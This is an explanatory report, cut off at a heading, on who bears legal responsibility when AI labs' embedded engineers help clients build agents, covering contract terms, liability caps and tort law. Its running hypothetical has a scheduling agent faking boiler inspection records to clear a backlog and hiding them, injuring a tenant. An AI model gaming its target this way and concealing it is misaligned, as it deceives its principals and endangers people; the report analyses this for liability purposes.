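# Who is responsible when AI labs help clients build agents that misbehave

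## How AI labs build agents inside client companies

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks in a business, such as looking up an account, booking a visit, changing a record or sending a letter. A company that wants an agent can buy access to a model and connect the tools itself, or it can get help from an AI lab, a company that trains models. The lab sends engineers to work inside the client's organisation, where they design, build and launch the agent with the client's staff. The result is a co-built agent.

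It is hard to assign responsibility when a co-built agent deceives customers, games the target its managers set, or does something nobody authorised. The lab that trained the model can blame the way others connected it to the business. Whoever connected it can blame the model or the client's instructions, and the client can say that it relied on experts. Contract law, product liability and professional negligence each give an answer, as does the cloud computing practice of dividing security duties between suppliers and customers. These answers conflict, and all depend on who did what during the build, and for whom.

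### A job title from Palantir

A forward-deployed engineer is an engineer on a technology supplier's payroll who works inside a client's organisation to build and launch systems there. The title comes from Palantir, an American data-analysis company that works for large corporations, defence organisations and governments. Hollands (2026), in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*, dates it to 2011, when Palantir gave it to its solutions and integration engineers and nicknamed them "Deltas", after the American special forces unit. Hollands writes for a venture capital firm and treats the new name mostly as a clever way to raise the standing of staff whom software companies had undervalued. There was more to it than the name, though. Until 2016 Palantir had more Deltas than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*

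Orosz describes a forward-deployed engineer as someone who alternates between the customer's team and the supplier's product team, so what the engineer learns on site feeds back into the product. At many startups, when a buyer is unsure whether the product will work for them, the sales staff offer a forward-deployed engineer to help integrate it. Every company defines the role a little differently, and Orosz found the line between engineer and consultant blurred at some. OpenAI created its version of the role in early 2025 and kept it separate from its "solution architects", whose work is closer to ordinary professional services.

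The role then spread fast. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports that postings for it rose more than 1,000% between January and August 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, while postings across the technology sector rose 13%. Fore gives no absolute numbers, and growth on that scale suggests that there were few postings to begin with. Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all hiring for the role in September. Paul Farnsworth, who runs the technology careers site Dice, told Fore that companies need the help because they have powerful models but get stuck when they try to connect them to their own data, older systems and ways of working.

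### Who employs the engineers, and who signs

The contracts behind these projects are mostly private, so we infer who signs them from who employs the engineers and who supplies the model.

In the simplest arrangement, the lab sends its own employees. OpenAI has a team for this, and Anthropic does similar work through what it calls Applied AI. The client then probably has two agreements with the lab, one for using the model and one for the engineering, though both may be in the same document. Zhao Ying (赵颖) writes in *全力推动企业部署AI！*, a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, that a typical team has one to five OpenAI engineers and works with the client for months to years.

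OpenAI added a second channel, the OpenAI Deployment Company, on May 11, 2026. OpenAI (2026) described it at launch as a partnership with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that fit software from different suppliers together). OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it. The company started with more than $4 billion of investment and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm with roughly 150 forward-deployed engineers and deployment specialists. It later agreed to buy Northslope, whose founders came from Palantir. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reported that the deal, then awaiting regulators, would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds. Some of OpenAI's own engineers are also joining the new company on temporary loan, according to Zhao, so engineers working in the same client's office may have different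 employers.

OpenAI's launch statement doesn't make clear how separate the Deployment Company is from OpenAI, describing it as "a new company", "a standalone business unit" and "an extension of OpenAI". Cooley, the law firm that advised on its formation, calls it a joint venture in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026). A client most likely signs with the Deployment Company for the engineering and with OpenAI for the model, though OpenAI promises customers "a unified experience" whichever company they deal with.

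Anthropic's counterpart looks similar to clients but is owned differently. Anthropic, the investment firm Blackstone and the private equity firm Hellman & Friedman, one of the founders, introduced Ode with Anthropic as a standalone company in July (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). Ode grew out of Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May. *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Ode has about 160 engineers and belongs to a $1.5 billion venture, to which three lead partners each committed around $300 million. If Anthropic is one of the three, it committed about a fifth of the money. OpenAI said outright that it controls its own venture, but neither Anthropic nor Hellman & Friedman claimed in the announcements that Anthropic controls Ode.

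Ode is presumably responsible for the engineering and Anthropic for the model. It is less clear who employs the engineers. Hellman & Friedman wrote that Fractional AI's team and engineers from Anthropic form Ode's "operational core", which could mean that the Anthropic engineers changed employers. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), describes its Applied AI staff working alongside the new firm's engineers, which sounds more like each company employing its own people. The same announcement lists community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as the intended customers. Anthropic wrote that these companies "lack the in-house resources to build and run frontier deployments", so they will also struggle to check what the engineers have built.

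Investors can have a stake in both sides of these contracts. The Deployment Company's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, all obvious potential customers. The Spanish bank BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company and an early client of OpenAI's engineers.

The big cloud companies kept their teams in-house. Amazon put $1 billion into a forward-deployed organisation within its cloud business, AWS, and Quartz (2026) reported that each client would get a pod of about five or six engineers, working in cycles of roughly 45 days. Microsoft announced the Microsoft Frontier Company, which despite its name is not a separate company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 industry and engineering experts. Directions on Microsoft (2026) could not establish whether the money was new, and its sources described the unit as largely a makeover of existing consulting groups.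 Keeping the teams in-house simplifies the client's paperwork, because Amazon or Microsoft employs the engineers and probably signs the contract too. However, it is less clear whose model the agent uses, because Microsoft lets customers choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, its own AI division and others.

Consultancies take part in nearly all of these arrangements and also run their own. CIO Dive reported that Accenture aims to add 1,000 forward-deployed engineers in a group devoted to Google's Gemini Enterprise. Accenture employs these engineers and almost certainly signs the contract. Deloitte is working with Google to supply such engineers for difficult client projects, according to Google Cloud's *Deloitte Accelerates AI Transformation on Gemini Enterprise* (2026). Anthropic says consultancies and integrators such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead the work for the largest companies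 using Claude. The Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran, whom Zhao cites, thinks the labs need consultancies because the labs lack access to boards and cannot discuss in depth how to reshape a whole business. OpenAI disputes this and says it talks to boards often.

| Arrangement | Who employs the engineers | Who probably signs for the engineering | Whose model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab's own team | The lab | The lab | The lab's |
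| OpenAI Deployment Company | The Deployment Company, with some OpenAI staff on loan | The Deployment Company | OpenAI's |
| Ode with Anthropic | Ode, with Anthropic staff on the team | Ode | Anthropic's |
| Cloud company's team | Amazon or Microsoft, sometimes with partner firms | Amazon or Microsoft | Its own or another lab's |
| Consultancy | The consultancy, sometimes with a lab's or cloud company's staff | The consultancy | A lab's |

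### From diagnosis to handover

OpenAI's launch statement outlines a typical engagement, and its job advertisements describe what the engineer does at each step. The engagement begins with a short diagnostic study of where AI would create the most value for the business. The client's leaders and operating teams then work with the engineers to choose a few workflows to automate. The decision about what to automate is therefore joint from the start, and the supplier advising the client earns more when the client automates more.

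The engineers then design and build the agent, connecting the model to the client's data, tools, controls and processes. Most of what they produce is the harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent. The lab's engineers have a large say in which records the agent may read and which it may change, what it must ask a person about, and how its instructions describe success. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an advertisement for a post in London, says the recruit will "own discovery, technical scoping, system design, build, and production rollout", working with the customer's engineers and specialists. The recruit will also write code where progress depends on it and "make trade-offs between scope, speed, and quality".

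OpenAI used the word "own" to tell applicants what the job is, so it is quite good evidence of who makes the technical decisions. But it is recruiting language and shouldn't be taken as an admission of legal responsibility.

The engineer's advice can change a design substantially. A team at the bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer gave them a new plan for it, which included a set of agents whose only task was to review the output of other agents. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, the bank's head of risk transformation said in the report that Zhao summarises. If accuracy has its usual meaning there, one answer in five was still wrong. Whether that is good enough, and for what use, is decided at the testing stage.

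Testing an agent mostly means running evaluations, which are sets of tasks with some way to score the results. Whoever writes the evaluations decides what counts as working. The agent is then launched, or put "into production". OpenAI tells job applicants that it will judge their success by production adoption, by measurable effects on the client's workflow, and by feedback from evaluations that changes OpenAI's products and models. The first two criteria reward getting the agent into use. The evaluations could in principle catch an agent that cheats, if someone thought to test for cheating.

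Handover is the point when the supplier's engineers leave and the client's staff start running the agent. Amazon describes it in the most detail. In Amazon's account, the client's engineers first observe, then help build the agent, and finally operate it on their own. Amazon leaves them the running systems, architectural documentation and runbooks (written procedures for operating the system), along with trained "internal champions" among the staff. It also leaves a structured map of the company's knowledge for the agents to consult, so that expertise is not lost when the engineers leave.

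Other suppliers plan to keep working with their clients. Anthropic said that the firm now called Ode would support customers over the long term, and Microsoft promises continuous improvement. OpenAI's advertisement describes the engineer's work only up to "stable production". But OpenAI also promotes systems that improve as new models arrive, so the model inside a finished agent may change after the people who tested it have left.

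### The financial-crime agent at FIS

One project shows the division of work in unusual detail. In May 2026, FIS, which sells technology to thousands of banks and other financial institutions, announced an agent for investigating money laundering, built with Anthropic. When a bank opens a case, the agent is meant to collect evidence from the bank's systems, compare the activity with known patterns of laundering, and bring the riskiest cases to a human investigator. FIS (2026) expects this to cut an investigation from hours to minutes (or from days to minutes, elsewhere in the same release).

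Anthropic supplies Claude, which does the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's engineers work inside FIS, where they co-design the agent, help set up the evaluation frameworks and teach FIS enough to build later agents by itself. FIS provides the data platform, the governance layer, the infrastructure and the relationships with the banks. The audit records stay on systems that FIS controls, even when a bank's data comes from elsewhere. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were to be among the first to deploy the agent, and general release was planned for the second half of 2026.

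The release consistently says that people make the decisions when they use the financial-crime agent. Jonathan Pelosi of Anthropic said that "every decision stays with the investigator". Stephanie Ferris, who runs FIS, described AI's authority a little differently, speaking of a provider standing between a bank's customers and "the AI making decisions about their money". But she was talking about the future of banking in general, and FIS's plans include agents for credit decisions.

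FIS also said it will evaluate the agent on lower cost per case, less low-value manual work and shorter review times. All three measure speed or expense, so an agent that skipped evidence and wrote a confident summary could do well on each of them. FIS has clearly thought about quality, since elsewhere it promises fewer false alarms, better written reports of suspicious activity, and conclusions that investigators can trace to their source data, and the press release may not list every test it plans to run.

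### Provider, integrator and client

In this report, the model provider is the company that trains the underlying model and supplies access to it. The integrator is whoever connects the model to the client's data, tools and processes. The client, which statutes often call the deployer, is the company that uses the agent in its business.

These names refer to the work each party does, so they sometimes differ from how the parties would describe themselves. FIS is Anthropic's customer commercially, but in the anti-money-laundering project the banks are the clients, because their investigators will use the agent on their cases. FIS is an integrator. Anthropic is both an integrator, because its engineers co-design the agent, and the model provider.

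A lab that sends its own engineers is usually both provider and integrator, because it trained the model and its staff wrote some of the harness. If the agent later misbehaves and the lab blames the integration, it is partly blaming its own employees. When a Microsoft team builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic is the provider and Microsoft the integrator, so each can credibly blame the other. The Deployment Company and Ode fall somewhere between these cases, because the integrator is a company with its own name and investors, but the lab's staff may still be involved. How much that corporate boundary matters legally is a question about duties of care.

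Clients often hold two roles too. The client's staff help build a co-built agent, and they act as integrators when they write prompts, grant permissions or connect a database. After handover, they may be the only integrators.

### What counts as an alignment failure

From here on, "alignment failure" means that an agent pursues something its principals did not intend, or hides what it did. The principals are the people the agent acts for. In a business, they are the client and the staff the client allows to instruct it. "Pursues" and "hides" describe the agent's conduct, whether or not the model wants anything.

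Plenty of other things go wrong with agents, and lawyers and engineers have more practice with most of them. Take an agent that books boiler inspections for a landlord:

- A bug is a fault in the code. A function swaps the day and the month, and inspectors arrive on the wrong date.
- An outage is a loss of service. The model is unreachable for a day and the agent books nothing.
- Misuse starts with a person. A dishonest contractor gets the agent to log visits that never took place, in order to collect the fees.
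- Bad configuration is a wrong setting. Someone enters an interval of 24 months where the rules require 12, and the agent faithfully books half the inspections it should.

The agent in these cases does not pursue a goal of its own or conceal anything. The same is true of honest errors, which are common with language models. An agent that misreads "visit arranged" in a note as "visit done" will create a false record, and would do so even if no target depended on it. The false record is an alignment failure if the agent enters "done" because that shortens the list it was told to shorten, or if it hides the entry from people who would object. Concealment is enough to make it an alignment failure but is not required, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal openly.

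The categories overlap in practice. Suppose a badly configured harness lets the agent mark an inspection complete without a certificate from the inspector. An agent under pressure to clear a list may then make a false entry, which is an alignment failure even though the loose permission made it possible. The term "alignment failure" therefore describes what the agent did, and the cause may lie in the model's training, the harness or the client's instructions.

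### The boiler case

Later sections apply their rules to one invented case. A housing company tells an agent it built with an AI lab, which schedules boiler inspections, to clear a backlog. The agent records inspections that never happened and hides this. A tenant is injured as a result and claims $3 million, and the company loses $12 million. In the previous year, the company had paid $2 million to use the model and $4 million for engineering.

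## The case that the client owns what its agent does

In the boiler case, the housing company decided to clear the backlog. It gave the agent access to the maintenance records, its staff knew what a real inspection certificate looks like, and it would have kept the savings. If a temporary clerk had invented the inspections, few people would blame anyone outside the company. The simplest view of responsibility is that the company is responsible for its agent in the same way.

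Another argument for holding the client responsible is about price. A lab charges the same rate for a model whether a school uses it to draft lesson plans or a landlord uses it to schedule safety checks. To charge for the danger of each use, the lab would have to investigate every customer, whereas the client already knows its own business. The client can keep a person in charge of the risky steps, insure against the remaining risk, pay the lab more to share it, or decide that the agent isn't worth having. If the two companies have settled this in a contract, nobody should rewrite the deal after something goes wrong. The argument is stronger when the lab only provides access to a model than when it helps build the agent, because a lab whose engineers have spent months in the client's office also knows how the agent will be used.

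Always holding the company whose work the agent was doing responsible has a practical advantage, because it works even when nobody can find out why the agent did what it did. Holding whoever caused the false records responsible would require an investigation, and every party would want someone else to be found at fault.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written something close to this view into their standard terms.

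### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

Business customers use OpenAI's models under its Services Agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, says the current version is dated December 1, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. The clauses discussed here come from the May 1, 2025 version and are probably largely unchanged in the current one. ConductAtlas quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the current text and describes the same cap on liability in a machine-written summary. OpenAI also kept most of the wording in an edition for US federal buyers, which the government approved in April 2026.

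OpenAI's agreement makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable. That is reasonable when a person reads an answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent acts on its own output. When the boiler agent marks a visit as done, the model writes a short text and the harness turns it into a database entry, perhaps before anyone has read it. The entry is still a use of an output, so the customer is responsible for it.

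OpenAI warrants only that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it provides them "as is" and disclaims any promise that they will suit a particular use or meet the customer's requirements. To show a breach, the housing company would have to find an untrue statement in the documentation. Public documentation is unlikely to include a promise that a model never makes up a record. However, the definition of documentation includes whatever OpenAI provides to the customer, so a design document from the lab's engineers might count. If the engineers wrote that the agent could not close an inspection without a certificate, and it could, the company would have a reasonable argument, as long as the agent was part of OpenAI's services.

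The agreement also contains indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses when an outsider brings a claim. OpenAI indemnifies its customers only against claims about intellectual property. The customer's indemnity is much wider, covering claims related to use that breaks the agreement, to the customer's content (the model's inputs and outputs), and to "Customer Applications". These are the customer's applications, products or services that integrate with an OpenAI API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The promise about applications applies even if the customer did nothing wrong.

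There are two limits on what OpenAI and its customer can recover from each other. Neither has to pay for indirect or consequential losses, including lost profits, and each party's total liability is capped at what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before the event behind the liability. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security commitments, or either party breaches confidentiality, the other can claim indirect losses too, but only up to the cap. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities or to the customer's bills.

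On paper the cap is mutual. It protects OpenAI far more, because the customer's largest exposure is usually its indemnity, which has no cap.

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, covers "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents, and related agentic features. It makes users responsible for any transactions the agents make and for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Users must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, which includes setting clear instructions and limits and reviewing what the agent does. ConductAtlas dates this new clause to September 30, 2026. The Service Terms prevail where they conflict with the Services Agreement.

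Section 14 clearly applies to OpenAI's own agent features, but it may not apply to an agent that engineers built for one client through the API, which may or may not use those features. OpenAI also states that "You decide" what access, authority and instructions the agent gets. This may be untrue of a co-built agent, since an OpenAI engineer may have chosen the permissions and written most of the instructions.

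### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must evaluate whether outputs are appropriate for its use, "including where human review is appropriate", and must tell its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. The terms are undated on Anthropic's site, but ConductAtlas gives their effective date as June 17, 2025.

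Anthropic warrants even less than OpenAI does. It warrants only that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing breaks none of its own corporate rules. It promises nothing about how the services will perform, so a client with a complaint would need to find a breach elsewhere in the terms. Anthropic also promises to obey the law, to protect confidential information and not to train models on the customer's content, but an agent that invents boiler inspections does not obviously break any of these promises.

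The client's indemnity is narrower at Anthropic, which could matter a lot for a co-built agent. The customer promises to cover claims related to its inputs and data, or to use of the service that breaks Anthropic's usage policy or certain other restrictions. Anthropic's terms have no equivalent of the promise about applications in OpenAI's terms. Anthropic could still argue that the tenant's claim relates to an input, since the housing company gave the model the instruction to "clear the backlog". The company would reply that the claim relates to the false records. I expect Anthropic's argument to be harder to win than OpenAI's argument about applications, because otherwise almost anything a model does could count as "related to" an instruction.

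Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's cap is twelve months' fees and doesn't apply to indemnities, but it has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It expressly covers claims in negligence and strict product liability, whereas OpenAI's limits apply to liability "under" its agreement, which leaves more room to argue about whether they cover claims that don't depend on the contract. California law, which applies to most of both labs' customers outside Europe, overrides part of these terms, because the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* in April 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

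Both labs give much less protection for unfinished features. OpenAI accepts no liability for anything it labels beta, preview or early access. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for beta services at the lower of $1,000 and twelve months' fees. A client should ask whether its agent depends on a preview feature, because that could reduce the lab's liability cap from several million dollars to $1,000 or nothing.

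### The boiler case in dollars

Suppose the housing company signed OpenAI's standard agreement and the tenant wins the full $3 million. The company's own loss is $12 million, so the total is $15 million.

To recover anything, the company first has to prove that the lab broke the contract. It will quite likely fail, because the lab promised so little.

If the company does prove a breach, it can claim only direct losses. The cost of sending real inspectors to every affected home is probably direct. The company cannot recover profits from management contracts it lost after the scandal. If $5 million of the $12 million is direct, the company recovers $5 million. If all $12 million is direct, it recovers the cap, which is $6 million if the lab received both the $2 million for the model and the $4 million for engineering.

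The cap depends on which company the customer paid. OpenAI counts the customer's payments to "OpenAI", which the agreement defines as one of a few named OpenAI companies. The OpenAI Deployment Company is not one of them, so if the housing company paid the Deployment Company for the engineers, the cap on the claim against OpenAI falls to $2 million.

| What the housing company can show | Lab pays | Company bears |
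| --- | --- | --- |
| No breach | $0 | $15 million |
| Breach, with $5 million of direct loss and all fees paid to the lab | $5 million | $10 million |
| Breach, with $12 million of direct loss and all fees paid to the lab | $6 million | $9 million |
| Breach, with $12 million of direct loss and only the model fees paid to the lab | $2 million | $13 million |

In the last row, the company might also have a claim against the firm that employed the engineers. If that firm used the same formula, its cap would be $4 million, and the two caps would add up to the same $6 million. But the company would have to prove a breach of each contract, and each defendant could blame the other.

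The cap also depends on when the agent fails. If it invents its first inspection fourteen months after the engineers leave, the engineering fees are outside the twelve-month window, and the cap is whatever the company paid for the model in the past year. The company could say that the "event" was the faulty build, not the false record, but that might not help, because it had probably paid very little when the agent was built.

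Gross negligence would remove the cap. California courts define it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. Engineers who forgot to require a certificate would probably not meet that definition, but engineers who launched the agent after seeing it fake records in testing might.

The tenant has no contract with the lab but can sue it directly for product liability. Under the standard agreement, the housing company would have to defend the lab and pay the $3 million, plus the lab's reasonable legal fees. This obligation has no upper limit, so if the tenant won $30 million, the company would owe all of it. OpenAI's indemnity also protects its affiliates, meaning companies it controls, and the Deployment Company appears to be one. The housing company could therefore have to pay for a claim about the Deployment Company's engineering, even though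 its payments for that engineering do not raise the cap on what it can recover from OpenAI.

A court might not go that far. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), California's Supreme Court said an indemnity generally doesn't cover the protected party's active negligence unless it mentions that party's own negligence, although the circumstances and the parties' intentions matter. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention OpenAI's own negligence. If the lab's engineers wrote the careless code, the housing company would have a serious argument that it never agreed to pay for their negligence.

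### Whose application is a co-built agent?

The standard terms are written for cases where OpenAI supplies a model and the customer builds something with it. When the two build an agent together, OpenAI's staff may have written half of it. The size of the client's indemnity then depends on whether the agent is a "Customer Application".

The agent probably counts as the customer's application. The definition requires that the application be the customer's and that it integrate with an OpenAI API, but not that the customer wrote the code. People ordinarily call an application theirs if they own and run it, whoever built it. The account rules also support this reading, because they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including that of consultants and anyone else it authorises to use the account. An OpenAI engineer who works through the client's account could fit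 that description. The client would then be responsible to OpenAI for the work of OpenAI's own employee, though it is hard to believe that anyone intended this.

The client has some decent counterarguments. "Services" include OpenAI's associated software and tools, which could cover a harness that OpenAI's engineers wrote. OpenAI also treats code that it delivers for installation on a customer's systems as part of the Services. If the harness falls under that provision, the documentation warranty would cover it. But the same provision forbids the customer from modifying the code, which makes little sense for an agent that the client's staff are supposed to take over and improve. Elsewhere, the terms distinguish agents that OpenAI built from agents that other users built, so OpenAI could have made that distinction here too.

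Under California's Civil Code, courts must interpret truly uncertain wording against the party that caused the uncertainty, and OpenAI wrote the form. Anthropic's terms prevent that argument by stating that neither party counts as the drafter.

We may never get a public answer, because both labs send most disputes to private arbitration. The next client with the same problem may not learn how a single arbitrator interpreted "Customer Application".

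A separate engineering contract could settle who is responsible, but there are no public copies of the contracts used by OpenAI's own forward-deployed team, the OpenAI Deployment Company, Anthropic's Applied AI team or Ode. Any of these contracts might give clients much better protection than the standard terms, or none.

One public document shows part of how OpenAI arranges this work. *Professional services security measures* (2026), updated on June 26, sets rules for subcontractors who serve clients on OpenAI's behalf under statements of work, the documents that describe a particular job. Before a subcontractor changes code or configuration in a client's live systems, it must security-test the changes and keep the evidence for at least a year. It must be able to attribute privileged actions to a named person or an approved service account. It must also reimburse OpenAI for the reasonable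 costs of cleaning up any security incident it causes, subject to any liability limits in its contract.

OpenAI thus has records of some of the code its side writes, and a way to recover some of its own losses from the people who wrote it. The client may not have either. The required tests check for security problems, such as known vulnerabilities in software packages, so an agent could pass all of them and still make up inspections.

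To divide responsibility for a co-built agent properly, a statement of work would have to deal with at least these points:

- whether the harness is part of the lab's services, a customer application, or partly each, with a list of which components are which;
- whether the client's indemnity excludes claims that arise from the supplier's work, including work by affiliates and engineers on loan;
- which fees count towards the cap, and for how long after handover;
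- what tests the agent must pass before launch, including tests for false records and concealment, and who signs off on the results;
- who may change the prompts, permissions or underlying model afterwards, and who must test the agent again.

It would also have to override the standard terms. A signed order form is a sensible place for these clauses, because OpenAI gives it priority over everything else in the agreement. A salesperson's emailed assurance isn't enough, because the agreement supersedes earlier communications on the same subject.

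### What buyers manage to change

A client's ability to price the risk depends on whether the lab will negotiate. California State University, a very large buyer, got only some of the concessions it sought.

The university signed with OpenAI on January 17, 2025 for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for higher education. Local News Matters (2026) reported that the first subscription cost $17 million and ran for 18 months, until the end of June 2026. According to NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), the university has renewed it for three years at $13 million a year. The terms below are from the original agreement, and the renewal may differ.

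In that agreement, OpenAI warranted that competent personnel would perform the services professionally and in line with industry standards. It also accepted responsibility for services performed by its employees, agents and subcontractors. Both promises would help a client with a lab's engineers on site, because the client could claim breach of contract if the engineering was bad. OpenAI also agreed to reimburse the university in full for investigating and repairing a security incident, and to carry insurance. If the work involved professional services such as software development, the policy had to cover at least $5 million per claim. The agreement omits the standard arbitration clause and sends disputes to the courts in San Francisco.

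A clause in the university's procurement rules generally bars contractors from winning the follow-on contract for a system if the university paid them to write specifications, design test requirements, evaluate test data or recommend purchases for it. This would be awkward for forward-deployed engineering, because a lab that diagnoses a client's problems, then builds the agent and helps to write its evaluations, does much of what the clause prohibits. But the clause makes a large exception for contracts that expressly include recommendations among the contractor's own products.

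The university got promises about how OpenAI would work, but even a buyer of this size accepted most of the risk of what the model would do. It remained solely responsible for the use of outputs, and it still had to indemnify OpenAI for claims about its applications as far as the law allows. The twelve-month cap also stayed. If the university paid evenly over the 18 months, the cap would have been about $11.3 million after the first year.

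Federal agencies got better indemnity terms. OpenAI removed the customer's indemnity from the federal edition, and the cap in that edition does not apply to injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence. But this reflects law more than bargaining, because the federal Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from promising to pay unlimited sums that Congress has not approved.

Data from TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, suggest that the labs' terms are fairly ordinary. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of online software sellers in general. Only 38% cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of online software sellers. TermScout puts the usual cap for online software at twelve months' fees, so OpenAI and Anthropic are following industry practice.

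The larger difference is in warranties. Law Journal Newsletters (April 2025) reported that 17% of the AI contracts in TermScout's data promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% for online software generally. OpenAI's thin warranty is therefore better than what most AI vendors offer, while Anthropic, like most vendors, makes no such promise.

The number of AI contracts behind these percentages is unclear. An earlier analysis of TermScout data in Legal Evolution (2022), which was not about AI, used 880 vendor forms, 117 customer forms and 289 negotiated agreements. It treated the negotiated agreements as the real evidence of market practice, since a form is only an opening offer. If the AI figures come mostly from forms, they overstate how much risk clients finally accept. The figures are also more than a year old, from a time when clients more typically bought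 standard model access than a co-built agent.

### When the agent deals with outsiders

The law gives this view more support on what the client owes to other people. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had flown. It linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

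Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

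The decision doesn't bind any court, and the chatbot made an ordinary error with no sign of concealment. No supplier was a party to the case, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. Its reasoning still fits the boiler case well, since it implies that if the agent writes to tenants that an inspector has visited, the housing company has told them so.

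American contract law reached a similar position long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to act or respond without human review. Under the act, two such agents can form a binding contract even if no human knew of the terms. According to the official comments, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts that electronic agents make, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

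If the boiler agent books forty contractors when the company wanted ten, these rules make it hard for the company to refuse to pay on the grounds that no employee approved the bookings. It would need another defence, such as showing that a contractor plainly knew the order was a mistake.

The drafters recognized in their comments that "tool" might no longer fit if electronic agents came to act autonomously and learn from experience, and they left courts free to adapt the definition. The rules are also about forming contracts, so they don't determine who pays when a false record leads to an injury. Like *Moffatt*, they establish whom an outsider can pursue, but not whether the client can recover the money from the lab.

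### The objection that the client's control is nominal

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, named this worry in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had also left them poorly prepared to take back control.

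A client could be in much the same position. It is officially in charge of an agent whose harness it did not design, running on a model it cannot inspect. Both labs' terms forbid reverse engineering. OpenAI may also update its services, and an update gives the client a right to leave only if it materially reduces what the services can do. An update that made a model more likely to fake a record might not qualify, since the agent would appear to be clearing the backlog faster.

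Some contract lawyers reason the same way. A model addendum published in Business Law Today (2024) requires the AI vendor to indemnify the buyer for certain liabilities, on the ground that the buyer "usually has no control over the AI system" apart from how the buyer uses it and what data the buyer feeds into it.

Alignment failures make this worse, because the duty to evaluate outputs works only if reading them reveals the problem. The boiler agent's records look exactly like records of real inspections, so a manager could read every one, as the contract requires, and find nothing wrong.

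Defenders of the client's responsibility can reply that the exceptions in the model addendum's reasoning are rather large. The agent's false statement led to a tenant's injury mostly because of how the client used the agent and what data it provided. The company could have required a certificate from the inspector before the agent closed an inspection. It could also have called twenty tenants a week to ask whether anyone had come, which requires no knowledge of AI and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Elish's pilots had a few minutes to understand what was happening to them, while a housing company has months and can postpone the launch.

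This is a good reply for a large company with its own engineers. It is less convincing for the community banks and regional health systems that Ode was set up to serve, which don't have such engineers. And it largely fails if the lab's engineers designed the checks and assured the company that they were enough, because in that case the company skipped the phone calls on the lab's advice.

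## The case that the lab answers as a maker under American law

The caps and disclaimers in a lab's standard terms limit what the lab and the housing company owe each other, but a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it, and the tenant in the boiler case never signed one. The tenant can still sue under tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have an agreement. If a court treats the lab as the maker of a defective product, the tenant may not need to show that anyone at the lab was careless.

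American courts once generally let a person sue over a badly made product only if that person had a contract with the manufacturer, a requirement called privity. New York's highest court abandoned it in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), after a wooden wheel broke on a car that Donald MacPherson had bought from a dealer. Buick was liable even though it had bought the wheel from another company. California's Supreme Court made manufacturers strictly liable in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), which meant that an injured person didn't have to prove carelessness. It extended this protection to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). The tenant, who has probably never used the agent, is a kind of bystander.

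The housing company's indemnity may later send the lab's bill to the company, but it takes nothing away from the tenant's own claim.

### What the tenant has to prove

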